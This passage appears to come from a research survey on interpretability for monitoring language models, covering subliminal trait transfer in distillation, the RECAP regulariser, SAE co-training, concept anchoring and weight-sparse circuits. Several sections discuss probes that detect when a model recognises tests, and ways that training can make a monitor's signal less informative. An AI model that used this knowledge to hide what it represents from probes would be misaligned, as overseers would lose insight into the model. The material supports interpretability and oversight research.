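Shared starting weights can also let a student pick up traits that its training data doesn't appear to contain. In *subliminal learning*, first described by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates lists of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student trained on those numbers can acquire the trait, as long as both models come from the same base model.

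*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the simplest demonstration. A teacher model and a student model start with identical weights, and each has two sets of outputs, one for naming handwritten digits and one with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to name digits. The student then learns to copy the teacher's second set of outputs, using only images of random noise. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs, but still acquires some of the teacher's ability to name digits.

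A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the meaningless outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about JΔ, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

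Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore tends to move in the same direction as the teacher did, bringing along whatever else the teacher learned. If the student had started elsewhere, the difference in outputs would reflect the gap between two unrelated networks, and the argument would fail.

The calculation covers only one small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the alignment in the digit experiment stayed weak but positive throughout training and helped to cause the transfer. A method meant to prevent the transfer reduced the alignment but didn't stop the student from learning the trait.

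The teacher and student may not always need a shared starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects. In that case, the answers themselves may reveal more about the teacher.

These experiments mostly test behaviour, and a student can acquire a trait without copying the teacher's internal representations. A company that distils a monitored model into a smaller network with random starting weights should expect to rebuild its probes. If the teacher recognised tests internally but its answers never depended on this, those answers would not train the student to learn the feature.

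## Can training be made to keep features readable?

Training can keep chosen features readable, at least in small models, if someone names the features in advance and can label examples of them. The simplest method adds a loss term that rewards the model for representing those features clearly. Other methods try to make a whole network easier to read without naming any features, and the best developed of these needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute for training. A feature that training has made readable may also have little effect on the model's behaviour.

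### Training the readers along with the model

Dingeto's main proposal is a regulariser called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It is the extra objective that first made common words easy to read from Pythia-160M, before further training without it undid most of the gain. Small linear classifiers, called heads, read the model's activations at one layer during training and predict facts that the developer has chosen. Their errors count towards the model's own loss:

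L = L_text(θ) + w L_heads(h(θ), y).

Here θ is the model's weights, h(θ) its activations, y the right answers and w the strength of the new term. Gradient descent improves the heads and also makes the model's activations easier for them to read. The answers come from outside the network, so the model can't lower this loss by discarding whatever the heads miss, as it could when Dingeto pulled activations towards their own reconstructions.

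In the toy model of superposition, the model keeps a rare feature despite a penalty if the loss weights errors on that feature heavily enough. RECAP adds this weight for features that training on text prediction alone would underweight.

Dingeto added prediction heads to Pythia-160M and continued training it on 500 million tokens. The heads were trained to predict whether each of K common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens, and which of those words, if any, was eight tokens back. Dingeto then ignored the heads and fitted new probes for the recent words on held-out text. The table compares these models with a control that had the same training but no heads. "Balanced" means that the loss gave extra weight to "present", the rarer answer.

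| Words (K) | Loss for recent words | Strength w | Extra text loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Fresh-probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 7% | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 1% | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 15–22% | 0.97–0.99 |

With 64 balanced words, the drop in the model's performance was too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −0.015 to +0.034 nats, over three pairs of runs). Keeping 512 words readable in a layer of 768 dimensions caused a much larger drop. That run also used a higher w, but the loss for recent words is averaged over all K words, so each word had a similar weight in both runs (0.1/64 = 0.0016 and 1/512 = 0.0020). The larger drop is therefore probably due mostly to the number of words, though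 the higher w also gave ten times the weight to predicting the word eight tokens back.

An unbalanced version with 512 words failed completely. The heads reached a low loss by predicting "absent" every time, so fresh probes could read nothing from the activations. If a word occurs in 1% of windows, a head can learn nothing about the activations and still have a loss of only 0.056 nats by always giving the word a probability of 1%. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693 nats. Balancing multiplies the loss on the "present" cases by up to 100. No constant prediction then does better than always predicting 50%, so the head can only improve by telling the cases apart. Dingeto found the failure only because the fresh probes were independent of the heads.

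The readability also has to be maintained, because it fades once the heads are removed. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step of further training preserved most of it, and after 2,000 steps a fresh probe could still identify the word eight tokens back with 89% accuracy. This should take little extra computation, but Dingeto did not measure its effect on the model's text prediction.

RECAP can help tools other than probes. Dingeto trained translators that turn activations into text on the RECAP and control versions of Pythia-160M. When a translator's output identified a word as recent, it was correct 44% of the time with the RECAP model and 6% with the control. A probe still did better, so even with RECAP the translator left out some of the information in the activations.

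Someone has to choose which features RECAP keeps readable, and it does little for the rest. In all eight RECAP runs, words outside the chosen set were only as readable as in the control. In Dingeto's much smaller story models, choosing some details made it harder to read the others, with accuracy falling from 21–27% to 10–15%. This did not happen in Pythia-160M, which may have had more spare capacity.

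Words are also unusually easy to label, since a short program can check whether one occurs. Nobody has similar labels for "the model believes this is a test". A developer could label prompts by whether they really are tests, but RECAP would then teach the model to recognise tests, including ones it would otherwise have missed. A probe would detect a fact the developer already knew, and the developer would learn little about what the model would have worked out by itself. Developers also need to distinguish RECAP from training that penalises a monitor's signal, which can make the monitor less informative.

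### Training a model together with sparse autoencoders

A developer who doesn't know which features will matter could train the model so that a more general tool, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), can read its features. Researchers tried this on a tiny language model trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The model had four layers of 64 dimensions, or roughly 200,000 weights excluding embeddings.

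The researchers attached an SAE at five points, before and after each layer, and added the SAEs' losses to the model's own loss. This penalised the model when its activations were hard to reconstruct from a few latents. They divided the reconstruction error by the size of the activations so that the model couldn't reduce the error by shrinking its activations.

They then trained new SAEs on the finished regularised model and on an ordinary one, and repeated the comparison for ten pairs of models. With about 50 latents active, the new SAEs' reconstructions harmed the regularised models' predictions less than the ordinary models' at every layer, although the difference at the third layer was unreliable. Fifty latents is a lot for a layer with only 64 dimensions, so the activations were still far from simple.

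The models trained with the extra terms predicted text slightly better than those trained without them, perhaps because the terms limited memorisation of a very small training text. Predictions got worse when the researchers made the terms too strong. Training SAEs throughout the network also adds computation, and the researchers doubt the method will become popular except where developers want a model that is as interpretable as possible.

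Better SAE scores don't show that the model kept its features. Activations can become easier to reconstruct because the model has lost whatever the SAE fails to capture, which is roughly what happened in Dingeto's collapse experiment. Several features could also have merged into one latent. The researchers noticed no merging in the latents they worked with, but they didn't probe both models for a fixed list of features, which is the comparison a monitor's operators would need.

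### Reserving a direction in advance

Unlike RECAP, *concept anchoring* fixes in advance where the model will store a feature. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tests this on a network with a few hundred weights, which compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four numbers and then reproduces the colour.

One regulariser kept each representation close to length 1, and another pushed different colours apart, a little like VICReg's protection against collapse. A third pulled examples labelled "red" towards a fixed point. The labels were deliberately unreliable, with even pure red labelled only half the time. Red still ended up in its assigned place, and the other vivid colours formed a wheel around the same centre. A further regulariser drew vivid colours into the plane where the wheel appeared, so the wheel did not form entirely on its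 own.

Later experiments needed only about 83 labelled examples of red among 96,064 training examples. Because the researchers knew red's direction, they could remove red by subtracting the part of each representation that pointed that way. The share of a colour's squared length that this removes is the squared cosine of its angle from red, so red loses all of it, a colour 45 degrees away loses half, and a colour at right angles loses none. The measured errors followed this pattern.

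Deleting the weights for the red direction was less precise, because it also damaged cyan, the colour opposite red. An anchor gives a feature a known direction, but it does not stop the network from using that direction for something else. When the researchers added a regulariser that cleared the direction early in training, before the network began using it for red, they could delete red without harming cyan.

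A fixed direction would be valuable for monitoring because nobody would have to search for the feature. If the anchor stayed in place during later training, it might also prevent the drift that makes frozen probes go out of date, but this is a guess. These experiments do not cover transformers, where a model could carry the same information outside the reserved direction, at another layer or token. Colour is also an easy case, since three numbers define it completely and similar colours have similar numbers. Deception has no such formula, and people would disagree about many of the labels.

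### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which almost every weight is exactly zero. Their method does not require a list of features. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense models and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

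Weight decay makes weights smaller but leaves most connections in place. A strict limit on the number of connections means each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading one concept over many neurons. An SAE, by contrast, may describe an activation with a few latents, but those latents can still interact through many weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to ensure that the interactions are also few.

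Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of neurons and connections, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

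One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

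Understanding a circuit can help researchers predict a model's mistakes before seeing them. One circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute that average, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

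Harder tasks gave messier results. The main parts of the quotation circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a researcher might be able to find it without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and components that the simplified account leaves out add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues also found that some concepts were still spread across several neurons, though much less than in dense models.

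In a model of fixed size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models improved both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that the optimiser has to track every possible connection, including those set to zero. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a model with ten million non-zero weights has ten billion weights to track. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

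OpenAI researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model beside an existing dense model, with a translator between the two sets of activations at every stage. When they changed "double" to "single" in the sparse model's quotation feature and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models, which are to extract circuits from existing dense models or to develop more efficient training methods.

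### Follow-up on circuits and single weights

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

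Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight can have a meaning across all of a model's training text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to identify those places. The program passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the program applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

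About 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed, compared with 0.4% of those from the dense Pythia-70M. Those two models were trained on different kinds of text. Drori's sparse and dense models make a fairer comparison because they share a design and training text. The pass rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Some of this gap may arise because a single weight in a dense model usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to measure and explain.

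The explanations are also limited. Most identify a particular token, such as "import", or a pattern in the tokens next to it. They predict when a weight matters but not what it computes. The programs could not express an idea like "this passage is about a person", so a weight involved in recognising deception would probably fail the test even if it had a clear role.

Some of these benefits may not require special training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary dense models already describe activations as sparsely as SAEs do. This fits Cammarata's view that researchers have exaggerated how tangled neurons are. If the finding holds in the largest models, developers might learn more by studying the neurons of ordinary models than by training sparse ones.

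### Is the readable feature the one the model uses?

RECAP guarantees only that a feature is present. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour hardly changed (an effect of about 0.003). The model might have retrieved the same words from earlier tokens, so this doesn't show that it never used them. It does show that a feature can be easy to read at a place where it has almost no influence. That may be enough for an overseer who wants to know what information a model holds, but not for one who wants to know why the model acted as it did.

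Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by running each one alone and by removing it from the model. The circuit alone could do the task, and the model did badly without it. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, partly because models have several routes to the same answer.

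Drori's results are more troubling because they suggest that searching for a small circuit can produce a mechanism the model doesn't use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. In other circuits, some neurons changed meaning once the rest of the network was removed. One of them detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

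The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the right pronoun matches the first name. In the examples Drori used for the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also get the pronoun right by using the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 runs of the search, 77 found a circuit that met the target. Many of these circuits used the second name and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have been using the first name.

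These failures are evidence against the search method more than against sparse training. Drori also replaced deleted activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used their average values, and thinks that averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits. A commenter on Drori's post suggests that the false circuits arise because a search that can switch off thousands of parts at once can choose parts whose effects happen to cancel, so that almost any small remainder gives the right answer. The commenter recommends switching off varying subsets of the parts outside the circuit instead, since a circuit that depends on this cancellation should fail when some of those parts are switched back on.
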